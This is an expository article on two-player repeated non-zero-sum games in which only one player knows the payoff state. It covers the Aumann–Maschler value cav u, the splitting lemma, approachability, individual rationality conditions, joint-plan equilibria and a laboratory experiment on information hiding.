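# Two-player repeated non-zero-sum games with incomplete information: what their equilibria are and whether players can reach them

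## What is the game, who knows what, and what counts as an equilibrium?

A repeated game with incomplete information is a model in which the same players play the same one-shot game (the stage game) again and again, while at least one of them lacks some fact about it, such as the payoffs. In the most studied version, only one of two players knows which stage game they are repeating. If their interests partly clash and partly agree, the game is non-zero-sum. Economists and mathematicians use such models to study arms control, trade in assets of uncertain worth, and competition between firms that do not know each other's costs. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each player, such that neither could do better by changing only their own.

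Sergiu Hart's *Non-Zero-Sum Two-Person Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (1982) illustrates the main difficulty with a trader who has inside information. The trader knows that a small company has just developed a very profitable product. If he buys a large block of shares at once, other people notice and buy too, and the price rises before he has made much money. Buying almost nothing would keep his secret but earn him almost nothing from it. The other traders can't be sure what a large purchase means, because the buyer might know of no new product and only want to start a rush.

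The theory grew out of a similar problem in diplomacy. In the early 1960s Oskar Morgenstern and Harold Kuhn founded Mathematica, a consulting firm in Princeton that worked for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency from 1964. In *An Interview with Robert Aumann* (Hart 2005), Aumann recalled that the first project dealt with weapons inspection and the second, from 1965, with the Geneva disarmament talks. Aumann and his colleague Michael Maschler noticed that the delegations met repeatedly, which suggested a repeated game. But neither side knew how many weapons the other held, and anything the Americans proposed might give the Soviets a hint about the American arsenal. Aumann and Maschler, later joined by Richard Stearns, developed the theory in reports to the agency between 1966 and 1968. For years other researchers could read these reports only in bootlegged mimeograph copies. MIT Press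 published them in 1995.

Aumann summarized the lesson by saying that in the long run "you cannot use information without revealing it". Hart added in the same conversation that when interests overlap, the informed player may want to reveal what he knows, and his problem is then getting the other player to believe him.

### The standard model

In the disarmament problem, both sides lacked information. According to the publisher's synopsis of the 1995 book on Blackwell's website, neither side even knew what a given agreement would be worth to itself, since that depended on the other's arsenal. The central model of the non-zero-sum theory is simpler because only one player has private information. Hart formulates it as follows.

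1. There is a finite set K of states. Each state k comes with two payoff matrices of the same size, A^k for player 1 and B^k for player 2. Player 1 chooses rows and player 2 chooses columns.
2. Before play begins, chance draws one state according to the prior p = (p^k), where p^k is the probability of state k. The state then stays fixed for good.
3. Player 1 learns the state. Player 2 knows only p.
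4. In every period both players move at the same time, player 1 choosing a row i and player 2 a column j.
5. Both then see the pair (i, j). Player 1 earns A^k(i, j) and player 2 earns B^k(i, j), but they do not observe these payoffs.
6. Both remember everything they have seen, and all these rules are common knowledge: each player knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on.

The assumption that players do not observe their payoffs matters only for player 2, since player 1 knows the state and can look up both matrices. If player 2 could observe his payoffs, he might infer the state from them, as *A parametrized version of the Borsuk Ulam theorem* (2007) notes. Renault, in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, illustrates the assumption with traders who bargain over units of an asset and learn its value only at the end.

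Player 1 need not know the exact state either. Suppose there are three equally likely states and player 1 can recognise only the third. Hart merges the first two into a single state with probability 2/3, whose payoff matrices are the averages of the original ones. Player 1 knows the state in this new game, which is strategically equivalent to the original.

Averages of this kind come up constantly. For any weights q on the states, write A(q) for the sum of the matrices q^k A^k, and B(q) likewise. Then u(q) is the expected payoff that player 1 can secure in a single play of the game with matrix A(q), whatever player 2 does:

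u(q) = max over x of min over y of A(q)(x, y),

where x and y are the players' mixed moves, that is, probability distributions over rows and over columns. Player 2 can secure v(q) in the game with matrix B(q), by the same formula with the roles exchanged. Both numbers describe a single play in which neither player acts on knowledge of the state.

### Strategies and the payoffs they bring

A strategy is a complete rule for play. Player 1's rule gives, for every state and every history of moves, the probability that he picks each row next. Player 2's rule can depend only on the history. John Harsanyi showed in 1967–68 how to fit such a situation into ordinary game theory by adding an opening chance move that only player 1 sees. Player 1 in state k is then called "type k", and player 2 faces an opponent whose type he does not know.

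Given a strategy for each player, let a_T^k be player 1's expected average payoff over the first T periods if the state is k, and let β_T be player 2's expected average payoff over the same periods, with the states weighted by the prior. If these numbers converge as T grows, their limits are the payoffs of the strategy pair. Player 1's payoff is a vector a = (a^k) with one entry for each state, and player 2's is a single number β.

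The two players are treated differently because player 1 knows the state when he chooses and player 2 does not. Suppose there are two equally likely states, and player 1's payoffs in them are either a = (2, 0) or a = (1, 1). Before the draw, he would expect 1 from either, but he chooses only after learning the state. If it is the first, he prefers (2, 0), since type 1 has no reason to care what type 2 would have earned. Player 2 cannot tailor his play to a state he does not know, so only his expected payoff over the states matters.

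Hart therefore calls a pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium if player 1 cannot raise his long-run average above a^k in any state k by changing his strategy, and player 2 cannot get more than β by changing hers. Using player 1's expected payoff would give the same equilibrium condition, since he can choose his best reply in each state. But we need the vector of payoffs to check whether type 2 would gain by behaving like type 1, because an average over types is not enough to determine this.

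### Short games, impatient players and the long run

There are three common ways to turn an endless stream of payoffs g_1, g_2, … into something that a player can maximise.

- In a finitely repeated game, play stops after T periods and a player gets the plain average of his T payoffs.
- In a discounted game, he gets (1 − δ)(g_1 + δg_2 + δ²g_3 + …), with a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. The factor (1 − δ) in front keeps the scale, so that a steady 3 per period is worth 3. One can also read 1 − δ as the chance that the relationship ends after any given period, in which case δ = 0.99 means an expected length of 100 periods.
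- In an undiscounted game, only the long-run average counts.

The long-run average may not exist. If a player earns 1 in the first period, 0 in the next 9, 1 in the next 90, 0 in the next 900 and so on, his running average swings between about 0.09 and 0.91 forever. Hart's definition therefore compares the low end of such swings under the equilibrium strategy with the high end under any deviation.

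A more serious problem is that nobody plays an infinite game. Uniform equilibrium addresses this by adding a condition on long finite games. A pair of strategies is a uniform equilibrium if its average payoffs converge and, for every ε > 0, there is a length T_0 such that in every finite version with at least T_0 periods neither player can gain more than ε by deviating. The same T_0 has to work for all deviations, whereas in a plain undiscounted Nash equilibrium it may depend on the deviation. Hart proved that in the standard model the two definitions give the same set of payoffs, so results about the infinite game are also approximate results about all sufficiently long finite games.

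The prisoner's dilemma shows how much hangs on the choice. Renault and Tomala (2011), in *General properties of long-run supergames*, use these payoffs, with player 1's first in each cell:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **D** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

There is only one state here, so both players have complete information. By always playing D, each player can guarantee himself at least 1 and hold the other to at most 1. Suppose both play C until someone plays D, and then play D forever. Over T periods, a deviator does best by waiting until the last period to play D, which raises his average payoff from 3 to 3 + 1/T. For any ε > 0, this gain is smaller than ε once T is large enough, so the strategies form a uniform equilibrium with payoffs (3, 3).

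They are not an exact equilibrium of any finite version, though. Renault and Tomala show that when the number of periods is fixed, every equilibrium of the repeated dilemma gives payoffs of exactly (1, 1), however large the number. With discounting, a player who deviates at once gets 4(1 − δ) + δ = 4 − 3δ, which is no more than the 3 from cooperating as long as δ is at least 1/3. So cooperation can be an exact equilibrium when players are fairly patient and there is no known last period. It can also be an approximate equilibrium in long finite games, but not an exact one, because a known last period rules out cooperation between players who will deviate for any gain, however small.

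The same construction supports many payoffs besides (3, 3). The players can agree on any pattern of moves and threaten to punish the first departure from it for ever. If they repeat the cycle (C, C), (C, C), (C, D), player 1 averages 2 and player 2 averages 10/3, and both still prefer this to 1. The folk theorem generalizes this. It states that in an undiscounted repeated game where both players know the payoffs and see all moves, the equilibrium payoffs are exactly those that are feasible and individually rational. Feasible means that some mixture of the cells of the matrix yields them, and individually rational means that each player gets at least the lowest payoff his opponent can hold him to. In the dilemma, player 2 can get as much as 11/3, which leaves player 1 with 1. Aumann gave the theorem its name because nobody could say who had first proved it; he told Hart that it "was in the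 air in the late fifties and early sixties".

The proof relies on complete information because each player must know what the agreed pattern is worth to him, and the punisher must know which moves will lower his opponent's payoff. When the state is hidden from player 2, he has to punish without knowing which matrix determines his opponent's payoffs, and the agreed moves may reveal the state.

Discounting would be closer to most real relationships. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) looks for strategies that are exactly optimal after every history for all high enough discount factors at once, and finds that a version of the folk theorem still holds when players see all moves. Forges, in *Fifty six years of cheap talk*, gives two reasons why the theory of hidden states nevertheless started from the undiscounted game: the results hold in all sufficiently long games, and player 1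 can use his first few moves as messages without lowering his payoff, because a finite number of periods doesn't affect a long-run average.

When payoffs are long-run averages, we can no longer take the existence of an equilibrium for granted. A finitely repeated game is a large finite game, so Nash's theorem applies. In a discounted game, two strategies that agree for the first thousand periods give nearly the same payoff, and this continuity lets us prove existence with a similar fixed-point theorem. The long-run average lacks this continuity, because two strategies can agree for a million periods and still give averages of 3 and 1. With complete information an equilibrium still exists, since the players can repeat an equilibrium of the stage game. This construction can fail when there is a hidden state, because one-shot equilibrium play may depend on the state, and player 2's beliefs then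 change after the first period.

*Games with incomplete information* (Forges, 2019) recounts that the 1968 report left the question open. Sylvain Sorin settled it for two states in 1983, and Robert Simon, Stanisław Spież and Henryk Toruńczyk settled it for any finite number of states in 1995. The 1995 proof uses a topological theorem similar to the Borsuk-Ulam theorem. The Borsuk-Ulam theorem is that any continuous map from a sphere to a flat space of the same dimension sends some pair of opposite points to the same place.

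Simon, Spież and Toruńczyk (2018), in *Games of Incomplete Information and Myopic Equilibria*, prove that an equilibrium exists if the first few periods carry some weight of their own, say a third of the total, and the long-run average carries the rest. Abraham Neyman had raised the question, and they report that their initial response was "definitively not!" The two kinds of existence proof are so different that they doubted the proofs could be combined.

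### How player 2 learns, and how far player 1 controls it

Suppose there are two equally likely states. In state 1, player 1 plays Top with probability 3/4 and Bottom with probability 1/4, and in state 2 he does the reverse. Player 2 knows this rule and sees Top. The probability that the state is 1 and player 1 plays Top is 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, and the overall probability of Top is 3/8 + 1/8 = 1/2. Player 2's posterior, his probability for state 1 after seeing the move, is therefore 3/8 ÷ 1/2 = 3/4. If he had seen Bottom, it would be 1/4.

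This is Bayes' rule. In general, if player 2's posterior after t periods is p_t, and player 1's strategy in state k picks row i with probability x^k(i), then after seeing i player 2 gives state k the probability

p_t^k x^k(i) / λ(i), where λ(i) = Σ p_t^l x^l(i), summed over all states l.

Player 2's own moves do not appear in the formula, because they depend only on what he already knew. If player 1 uses the same probabilities in every state, the factor x^k(i) cancels and the posterior equals the prior, so such play is called non-revealing.

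Before player 1 moves, the posterior that player 2 expects to hold afterwards equals his present one, so the posterior is a martingale. Row i comes up with probability λ(i), so the expected posterior is the formula multiplied by λ(i) and summed over all rows. The λ(i) cancels and the x^k(i) add up to 1, which leaves p_t^k. For example, suppose player 1 draws again by the same rule after a first Top. A second Top has probability 5/8 and raises player 2's posterior from 3/4 to 9/10, while Bottom has probability 3/8 and lowers it to 1/2. The average is 5/8 × 9/10 + 3/8 × 1/2 = 3/4.

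The posterior probability of each state is a martingale that stays between 0 and 1, so it cannot keep moving much. The expected square of each step equals the rise in the expected square of the posterior. When the steps are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, and the total for state k cannot exceed p^k(1 − p^k). With even odds that is 1/4, however long the game lasts. Renault uses this to bound the average step. With two states and even odds, the average change, added over both states, is at most 0.01 per period over 10,000 periods. This bound quantifies Aumann's maxim. Player 1 can reveal only a limited amount of information, so in nearly all periods of a long game he must play almost as if he did not know the state. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) still relies on the convergence of the posterior to extend the theory beyond average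 payoffs.

So player 2's beliefs must average out to the prior. The splitting lemma, due to Aumann and Maschler, is the converse: player 1 can produce any finite spread of posteriors that does average out to the prior. Let the target posteriors be p_s, one for each message s, and let λ_s be positive weights that add up to 1, with p = Σ λ_s p_s. In state k, player 1 sends message s with probability

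x^k(s) = λ_s p_s^k / p^k.

For each state these probabilities add up to 1, because the λ_s p_s^k add up to p^k. The overall chance of message s is Σ p^k x^k(s) = λ_s Σ p_s^k = λ_s. By Bayes' rule the posterior on state k after s is then p^k x^k(s) / λ_s = p_s^k, as required. (If p^k = 0 the state never occurs and any odds will do.)

For example, suppose state 1 has probability 0.4 and player 1 wants player 2 to end up believing that its probability is either 0.8 or 0.2. These beliefs must occur with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, since 1/3 × 0.8 + 2/3 × 0.2 = 0.4. Player 1 therefore sends the first message with probability 2/3 in state 1 and 1/9 in state 2, and otherwise sends the second. He needs no separate channel, because n choices between two rows can encode 2^n messages, and in the undiscounted game those n moves don't affect his long-run average payoff.

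*Markov games with frequent actions and incomplete information* (2013) describes the lemma as a measure of how far an informed player can "manipulate" the other's belief by a public announcement. The word can mislead, because player 2 updates his belief according to the strategy he thinks player 1 is using, and in equilibrium he is right about that strategy. But if player 1 secretly sent the first message in both states, player 2 would not notice and would move his belief to 0.8 every time, twice the true probability. Simon and colleagues make the same point about deviations in general. Player 2 keeps updating according to the strategy he expects unless player 1 makes a move which that strategy rules out.

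In Bayesian persuasion, a popular model in economics that uses the same lemma, the sender commits in advance to a reliable experiment that picks the message, as Forges explains. Player 1 cannot commit this way in the repeated game. If his strategy chooses at random between two messages in some state, he must expect the same payoff in that state after either message, or he would always send the better one.

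## How much can each player secure against a hostile opponent?

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat to play D forever sustains cooperation because D limits the other player's payoff to 1. Players still need threats when the state is hidden, so we have to know how low each can push the other's payoff. To find out, we imagine an opponent who ignores his own payoff and only wants to reduce ours. This makes the game zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, gives the same reason for studying zero-sum games before general ones.

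We need to solve two such games. In the first, player 2 punishes player 1 without knowing which matrix determines player 1's payoffs. In the second, player 1 punishes player 2 and can use his knowledge of the state to do it. Aumann and Maschler's theorem covers both. We start with the first game, where player 1 receives A^k and player 2 tries to keep this payoff low.

### Two games where player 1 should not show all he knows

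Renault illustrates the problem with small games that have two equally likely states. Player 1's payoffs in one of them are:

| | State 1: Left | State 1: Right | State 2: Left | State 2: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In a one-period game, player 1 would play Top in state 1 and Bottom in state 2, and he would expect 1/2 whichever column player 2 picked. But if he does this in the first period of a repeated game, player 2 learns the state. From the second period on, player 2 can play Right if the first move was Top and Left if it was Bottom, and player 1 earns nothing more. His expected average over T periods is 1/(2T).

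Suppose instead that player 1 ignores the state and chooses a row by a fair coin toss in every period. He then expects 1/4 per period, whatever player 2 does. Now let p be the probability of state 1. The averaged matrix has p in the top left corner, 1 − p in the bottom right corner and zeros elsewhere. Player 1's best non-revealing move is to play Top with probability 1 − p, which gives him p(1 − p) against either column. So u(p) = p(1 − p), and u(1/2) = 1/4. He can't do better than this in the long run, so he should reveal nothing about the state.

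The other game has a third column:

| | State 1: Left | State 1: Middle | State 1: Right | State 2: Left | State 2: Middle | State 2: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| **Bottom** | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Here player 1 averages 0 whether they hide the state completely or reveal it completely. If they hide it, player 2 considers the two states equally likely and plays Right, so player 1's choice of row makes no difference. If they reveal it, player 2 plays Middle in state 1 and Left in state 2.

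But player 1 can do better by revealing part of what he knows. He can pick a row as in our earlier example of Bayes' rule (Top with probability 3/4 in state 1 and 1/4 in state 2) and then play it in every period. Player 2's posterior for state 1 is then 3/4 after Top and 1/4 after Bottom. The three columns give player 1 an expected 3, 1 and 1 after Top, and 1, 3 and 1 after Bottom, so he expects at least 1 per period whatever player 2 does. Right no longer holds him to 0, and player 2 is not sure enough of the state to do so with another column.

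### The value is cav u(p)

Both answers can be read off the graph of u. In the second game u(p) is the smallest of 4p, 4(1 − p) and |4p − 2|. It has two peaks of height 1, at p = 1/4 and p = 3/4, with a dip to 0 between them. Player 1 gets across the dip by splitting the prior into the two posteriors under the peaks. The concavification, cav u, is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u, and at p = 1/2 it equals 1. In the first game u is already concave, so cav u = u and there is nothing to gain from a split. (At the other extreme, Renault has a game with u(p) = −p(1 − p), where cav u is 0 everywhere and player 1 simply uses his information in every period.)

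Aumann and Maschler proved that this works in general. The zero-sum repeated game with prior p has value cav u(p). Player 1 has a strategy that secures this average payoff to within any ε > 0 in all sufficiently long games, and player 2 has a strategy that holds him to it to within ε.

Player 1's half of the proof is that he can secure cav u(p). He secures u(p) by playing an optimal mixed move of the averaged game in every period. If the prior p is an average of posteriors p_s with weights λ_s, the splitting lemma lets him first send a message that produces these posteriors, and he can then secure u(p_s) after message s. This guarantees him the sum of the λ_s u(p_s), and the largest such sum over all splits is cav u(p).

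For the other half, fix any strategy of player 1 and suppose for the moment that player 2 knows it.

1. In every period player 2 computes his posterior p_t and plays the mixed move that holds player 1 to u(p_t) in the game with matrix A(p_t).
2. If player 1's move did not depend on the state, he would expect at most u(p_t) in that period. If it does depend on the state, he may get more, but the same dependence moves the posterior. The extra payoff is at most M times the expected change in the posterior, where M is the largest payoff in absolute size.
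3. The posterior averages out to p. Since cav u is concave and lies above u, the expected value of u(p_t) is at most cav u(p).
4. The posterior cannot keep moving much, as we saw in the last section. Averaging over T periods, player 1 gets at most

cav u(p) + M Σ √(p^k(1 − p^k)) / √T.

In the first game, with M = 1 and even odds, this is 1/4 + 1/√T, or 0.26 after 10,000 periods.

Player 2 can enforce this bound without knowing player 1's strategy. A game of T periods is a finite zero-sum game, so by the minmax theorem the most that player 1 can secure equals the least that player 2 can hold him to. The bound applies to the first quantity and therefore to the second, so player 2 has a single strategy that holds player 1 to the bound whatever player 1 does. In a longer game, player 2 can restart this strategy every T periods, ignoring what happened before. By choosing T large enough, he can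 hold player 1 to a payoff as close to cav u(p) as he likes.

### Do people hide what they know?

Jacquemet and Koessler (2011), in *Using or Hiding Private Information?*, tested the theory at the University of Strasbourg in June 2007. Two of their three games are the ones above, with the payoffs multiplied by 10 in the first, and multiplied by 1.5 and then increased by 3 in the second. In the third game, player 1 should reveal everything. In all three games, the states were equally likely, and in each state one row was at least as good for player 1 as the other, whatever player 2 did, so subjects could easily see how to use the information.

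Pairs of subjects stayed together and kept their roles for 20 repeated games, four of each length from one to five periods. Thirty-three pairs played the hiding game, 11 the partial revelation game and 12 the full revelation game. A control group also played the hiding game, with neither player informed. Subjects earned one euro for each point of their average in three randomly picked games. The informed players' average payoffs per period were as follows.

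| Game | | 1 period | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Long-run value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide everything | predicted | 5.00 | 3.75 | 3.33 | 3.21 | 3.07 | 2.50 |
| | observed | 4.62 | 3.14 | 3.53 | 3.09 | 2.65 | |
| Reveal part | predicted | 6.00 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| | observed | 5.52 | 5.22 | 4.45 | 4.60 | 4.75 | |
| Reveal everything | predicted | 5.00 | 4.50 | 4.33 | 4.25 | 4.20 | 4.00 |
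| | observed | 4.71 | 4.65 | 4.40 | 4.36 | 4.21 | |

Most of these averages are close to the predictions. All but one lie between the one-period value and the long-run value, and the exception (4.45 with three periods in the partial revelation game) is just below the long-run value of 4.50. The agreement in the hiding game is weaker evidence than it looks, because payoffs varied so much between pairs that the standard error of each average is more than a quarter of a point in games of two to four periods. The test could therefore easily miss a gap of half a point.

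The subjects' moves fit the theory less well. In the hiding game, player 1 should choose the row that is favourable in the true state about half the time until the last period, when he no longer needs to hide the state. With four or five periods, optimal play reveals a little information earlier. In the first of four periods, for instance, he should choose the favourable row with probability 4/7. Informed subjects chose it too often. In two-period games they did so 89% of the time in the first period, and their payoff was significantly below the prediction. In five-period games the frequencies in periods one to five were 58%, 71%, 74%, 85% and 98%. Uninformed subjects in the control group, who could not know which row was favourable, chose it between 43% and 57% of the time.

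People found it hard to act as if they knew nothing, but they used their information less when they had more periods ahead of them. They did much better when the information was worth using. In the full revelation game, they chose the favourable row at least 94% of the time. In the partial revelation game, the prediction for the early periods of the longer games was 75%, and the observed frequencies ranged from 66% to 89%.

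An earlier two-period experiment by Nick Feltovich also found that informed players revealed too much, which suggested that in longer games they might do worse than if they had known nothing. In Jacquemet and Koessler's experiment, however, informed players earned more than the control group at every length, for example 2.65 against 2.10 with five periods. If they had always played the favourable row against an opponent who understood this, they would have averaged only 1. Their opponents did learn from the moves, averaging 7.8 points out of 10 when the informed player had chosen the favourable row in at least half of the earlier periods, and 4.0 otherwise.

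### How player 2 can hold down every type at once

The value is an average over the states, but a threat against player 1 has to work in each state separately, because he knows which one he is in. This requires approachability, a method that David Blackwell published in 1956. *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring* (2011) describes the idea as player 2 keeping player 1's average payoff in every state below a target for that state, rather than minimising his expected payoff.

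Let a = (a^k) be the targets, and suppose that q·a = Σ q^k a^k ≥ u(q) for all weights q. After each period, player 2 computes, for each state, the average payoff player 1 would have so far if that state were the true one. He can do this because he has seen all the moves and knows all the matrices. If no average is above its target, he may play anything. Otherwise he scales any amounts by which the averages exceed their targets so that they add up to 1, and uses them as the weights q. He then plays the mixed move that holds player 1 to u(q) in the game with matrix A(q).

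This pushes the averages back towards the targets. Whatever player 1 does next, his expected payoffs, weighted by q, add up to at most u(q), and therefore to at most q·a. Renault shows that after t periods the expected distance between the averages and the permitted region is at most 2M/√t, where M now bounds the length of the payoff vectors.

In the hiding game with even odds, a suitable target is 1/4 for each state. Player 2 only has to count how often (Top, Left) and (Bottom, Right) have come up. If their frequencies are 0.31 and 0.27, they exceed the targets by 0.06 and 0.02, which gives weights of 3/4 and 1/4. Player 2 should now play Left with probability 1/4 and Right with probability 3/4. Either row then gives player 1 a weighted payoff of 3/16, which is below the target of 1/4. Player 2 calculates the weights from past payoffs and needs no theory of player 1's strategy, even though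 the weights resemble a belief about the state.

The prior only affects which targets player 2 would like to choose. If state 1 has probability 0.8, the value of the hiding game is 0.16, and he can achieve it by setting a low target of 0.04 for state 1, the likely state, and a higher target of 0.64 for state 2. In general, he takes a line (or a plane, with more states) that touches the graph of cav u at p, and uses its heights at the points where one state is certain as his targets. Elon Kohlberg showed in 1975 that this gives player 2 an explicit optimal strategy for the zero-sum game.

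### The two individual rationality conditions

We can now work out which payoffs are individually rational when the interests of the players are not opposed. Suppose an equilibrium gives player 1 the payoffs a = (a^k). Player 2's strategy must then keep type k from getting more than a^k by any deviation, for every k at once. According to Hart, player 2 can do this if and only if

q·a ≥ u(q) for every probability vector q on the states.

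The condition is also necessary. If q·a < u(q) for some q, player 1 can ignore the state and play an optimal mixed move of the game with matrix A(q) in every period. The average of his payoffs across states, weighted by q, is then at least u(q), so he gets more than a^k in at least one state k.

We have to check the condition at every q, not only at the prior. In the hiding game with even odds, the payoffs a = (0.04, 0.5) average 0.27, which is more than the value of 0.25. But with weights 3/4 and 1/4 they average 0.155, which is less than u(3/4) = 0.1875, so player 2 cannot hold both types down to these levels. In this game the condition is equivalent to √a^1 + √a^2 ≥ 1, with neither payoff negative. The pairs (0.25, 0.25) and (0.04, 0.64) satisfy it with equality.

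The condition does not depend on the prior, as long as every state has some probability, so player 2 can enforce the same set of vectors under any such prior. Player 1 already knows the state when he considers deviating, so its prior probability doesn't matter to him. Player 2's punishment depends only on the matrices and the moves he sees.

Player 2's condition does involve the prior, because he doesn't know the state and cares about his expected payoff. To punish him, player 1 plays the zero-sum game in which his own payoffs are the −B^k. The one-shot value of the averaged game is then −v(q), so by the theorem the repeated game is worth cav(−v)(p) to player 1. Turning the signs round, he can hold player 2 down to vex v(p), the largest convex function that is nowhere above v, and no lower. An equilibrium must therefore give player 2

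β ≥ vex v(p).

If player 1 has already revealed something by the time player 2 deviates, the posterior takes the place of p.

Knowing the state can make player 1's threat stronger. Suppose player 2's payoffs are the negatives of those in the three-column game above, whatever player 1's own payoffs are. At even odds, v(1/2) = 0, so an opponent who did not know the state could not push player 2's average payoff below 0. Player 1 can push it down to −1 by partly revealing the state while punishing him. Player 2 would be better off without this information, but he can't help drawing conclusions from player 1's moves. Even if he ignored those moves and always played Right, he would still average −1.

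### When payoffs are not averages

All this assumes that players care about their average payoff. An investor might also care about how much his profits fluctuate, and a research firm about whether breakthroughs come often enough. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* covers such cases as long as the payoff is tail measurable, which means that changing finitely many moves never affects it. Long-run averages have this property, unlike discounted payoffs. The paper proves that player 1 can still secure exactly cav u(p), where u is now the value of the infinite game in which neither player knows the state. He still needs only one message, at the start. Spreading the information out would not help him, because player 2 could wait until it had all arrived without losing anything.

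What player 2 can do is another matter. Consider a game with two equally likely states, in which the players take turns to choose l or r. The payoffs to player 1 depend only on who keeps choosing l for ever, even if only now and then:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 2 keeps returning to l | −1 | 2 |
| Player 2 stops, player 1 keeps returning to l | −2 | 1 |
| Both stop | 0 | 0 |

Here cav u(1/2) = 1/4, so player 1 can secure 1/4. But player 2 cannot hold him below 1/2, so the game has no value. To see why, suppose player 1 knows player 2's strategy. Player 1 plays r until he is almost certain whether player 2 would keep returning to l if player 1 went on playing r. If so, player 1 keeps playing r and expects the average of −1 and 2, which is 1/2. If not, he keeps playing r in state 1, where he gets 0, and switches permanently to l in state 2, where he gets at least 1, so he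 again averages at least 1/2.

The proof for long-run averages avoided this problem because player 2 could look at a payoff in every period and adjust his play. Without payoffs for single periods, he has to react to his posterior, which he can't compute unless he knows player 1's strategy. The higher number is the relevant one for threats, because in an equilibrium player 2's punishment is part of a fixed strategy and player 1 chooses his best reply to it. In this game, player 2 therefore has no credible punishment that leaves player 1 with an average below 1/2. It remains an open problem which properties of the payoff, short of being a long-run average, ensure that a value exists.

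## What is the simplest kind of equilibrium, and does one always exist?

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the players agree on a pattern of moves and threaten to punish any departure from it. When only player 1 knows the state, the simplest equilibria work the same way, except that player 1 first sends one message about the state, and this message determines which pattern the players follow. Aumann, Maschler and Stearns introduced the idea in 1968 and called it a joint plan.

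### One message, then a fixed pattern

A joint plan consists of

- a finite set of messages;
- for each state k, the probabilities with which player 1 sends each message, so that Bayes' rule gives player 2 a posterior p_s after message s;
- for each message s, a pattern γ_s, which fixes how often the players use each pair of moves (i, j) in the rest of the game.

Write A^k(γ_s) for player 1's average payoff from the pattern in state k, and B(p_s)(γ_s) for what player 2 expects from it once he has heard the message. The plan is an equilibrium if there is a payoff vector a = (a^k) for player 1 such that:

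1. B(p_s)(γ_s) ≥ vex v(p_s) after every message s.
2. A^k(γ_s) = a^k for every message that type k sends with positive probability, and A^k(γ_s) ≤ a^k for every other message.
3. q·a ≥ u(q) for every probability vector q.

Conditions 1 and 3 are the individual rationality conditions from the last section, with player 2's posterior in place of the prior. Condition 2 is needed because player 1 cannot commit to the odds with which he picks a message. (Hart notes that one of the conditions in the 1968 report was slightly too weak, as Sylvain Sorin had pointed out.)

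Player 1 codes the message in his first few moves, during which player 2 can do anything. After that, both follow a fixed sequence of moves with the right frequencies. If player 2 should play some column a quarter of the time, he plays it every fourth period. Since nothing in the sequence is random, each player notices at once if the other departs from it.

There are three ways to deviate:

- Player 1 may leave the sequence, or start with moves that are not in the code. Player 2 then switches to the approachability strategy, which holds every type k to a^k at once. Condition 3 makes this possible.
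- Player 1 may send a message that is meant for another state. Player 2 can't notice this, but by condition 2 it gains player 1 nothing.
- Player 2 may leave the sequence. Player 1 then plays the zero-sum game against him, starting from the posterior p_s, and holds him to vex v(p_s). By condition 1 he was already getting at least that much.

Sorin (1983), in *Some results on the existence of Nash equilibria for non-zero sum games*, showed that these strategies form a uniform equilibrium.

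### A game where honesty and silence both work

Suppose that the states L and R are equally likely and only player 2's action affects the payoffs. In each cell, player 1's payoff comes first.

| | l | m | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State L** | 2, 4 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **State R** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 2, 4 |

Let q be the probability that player 2 gives to L. He expects 4q from l, 3 from m and 4(1 − q) from r, so v(q) is the largest of these three numbers. The function v is convex, so vex v = v. He prefers m when q is between 1/4 and 3/4. A hostile player 2 would choose the action that is worst for player 1, so u(q) is the smallest of 2q, 1 and 2(1 − q), which is never more than 1.

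In the fully revealing plan, player 1 plays Top in the first period if the state is L and Bottom if it is R. From the second period on, player 2 always plays l if that first move was Top and r if it was Bottom. This gives a = (2, 2) and β = 4. Player 2 gets 4 after either message, and v(0) = v(1) = 4, so condition 1 holds. Each type of player 1 gets 2 by telling the truth and 0 by lying, so condition 2 holds. For every q, q·a = 2, which is more than u(q).

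In the silent plan, player 1's first moves carry no information and player 2 plays m forever. This gives a = (1, 1) and β = 3. Player 2's payoff equals v(1/2), there is no message to lie about, and q·a = 1 is at least u(q) for every q. Both players are worse off than under the revealing plan. But player 1 cannot tell player 2 the state if player 2 ignores player 1's moves, and player 2 is right to ignore them if they carry no information.

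Partial revelation adds no new payoffs in this game. Player 2 plays l only if a message raises his probability of L to at least 3/4. Another message must then lower it below 1/2, after which he plays only m or r. Type L strictly prefers the message that leads to l and type R strictly prefers the other, so neither type is willing to randomize between them. Joint plans can therefore produce only the two payoffs above, though more elaborate equilibria, such as a lottery between the two plans, produce others.

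A silent plan, in which player 1 reveals nothing, always exists if player 1's moves don't affect payoffs, because player 2 can play his own best action given the prior. Existence is difficult to establish only when player 1's moves can affect payoffs as well as convey information.

### A game where neither works

In one game of this kind, player 1 gets 1 whenever his row fits the state (Top in L, Bottom in R), and another 2 whenever player 2 plays l. Player 2 gets 1 for naming the state correctly.

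| | State L: l | State L: r | State R: l | State R: r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 1 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let the prior probability of L be 1/3. If player 1 reveals the state, player 2 will play l after the message "L" and r after the message "R". Type R then gets at most 1 by telling the truth and at least 2 by lying, so full revelation is not an equilibrium.

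An equilibrium in which player 1 reveals nothing fails for a different reason. At a belief of 1/3, player 2 will play only r. In any pattern that doesn't depend on the state, type L then earns the frequency of Top and type R earns the frequency of Bottom, and these add up to 1. But type L can guarantee itself 1 by always playing Top, and type R can do the same by always playing Bottom, so at least one of them would deviate.

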